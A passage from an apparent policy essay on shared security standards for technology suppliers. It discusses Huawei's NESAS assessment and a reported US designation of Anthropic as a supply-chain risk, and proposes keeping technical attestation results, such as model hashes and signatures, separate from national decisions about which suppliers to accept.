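A joint standard would not force anyone to buy the equipment that passes it. Huawei's 5G equipment passed the NESAS security assessment, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, but the United States and several of its allies still kept Huawei out of their networks. A government may reasonably fear what a supplier could be ordered to do in the future, which tests of current equipment cannot settle. A government that rejects equipment for this reason should say so instead of claiming that the equipment failed.

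### When allies disagree about a supplier

The Pentagon designated Anthropic, a US AI developer, a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

American courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear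 its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Suppose a Dutch ministry and the Pentagon both checked the same copy of Claude. They could get the same hash, valid signature and attestation results, and the Pentagon would still refuse the model. If a joint scheme had only one list of acceptable suppliers, the American designation might remove Claude from Dutch ministries too, or the Netherlands might have to block a decision that an American court had upheld.

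The scheme could record technical results separately from national decisions about suppliers. The record of each decision would list the government that made it, its legal basis and any appeal. The decision would not count towards the three signatures needed to revoke a key permanently.

Attestation could at least narrow the disagreement. If the ministry ran fixed weights on its own machines, Anthropic could not change them later without changing the hash. The ministry would then have to decide whether it trusted how Anthropic had trained the model, and the Pentagon could decide differently.
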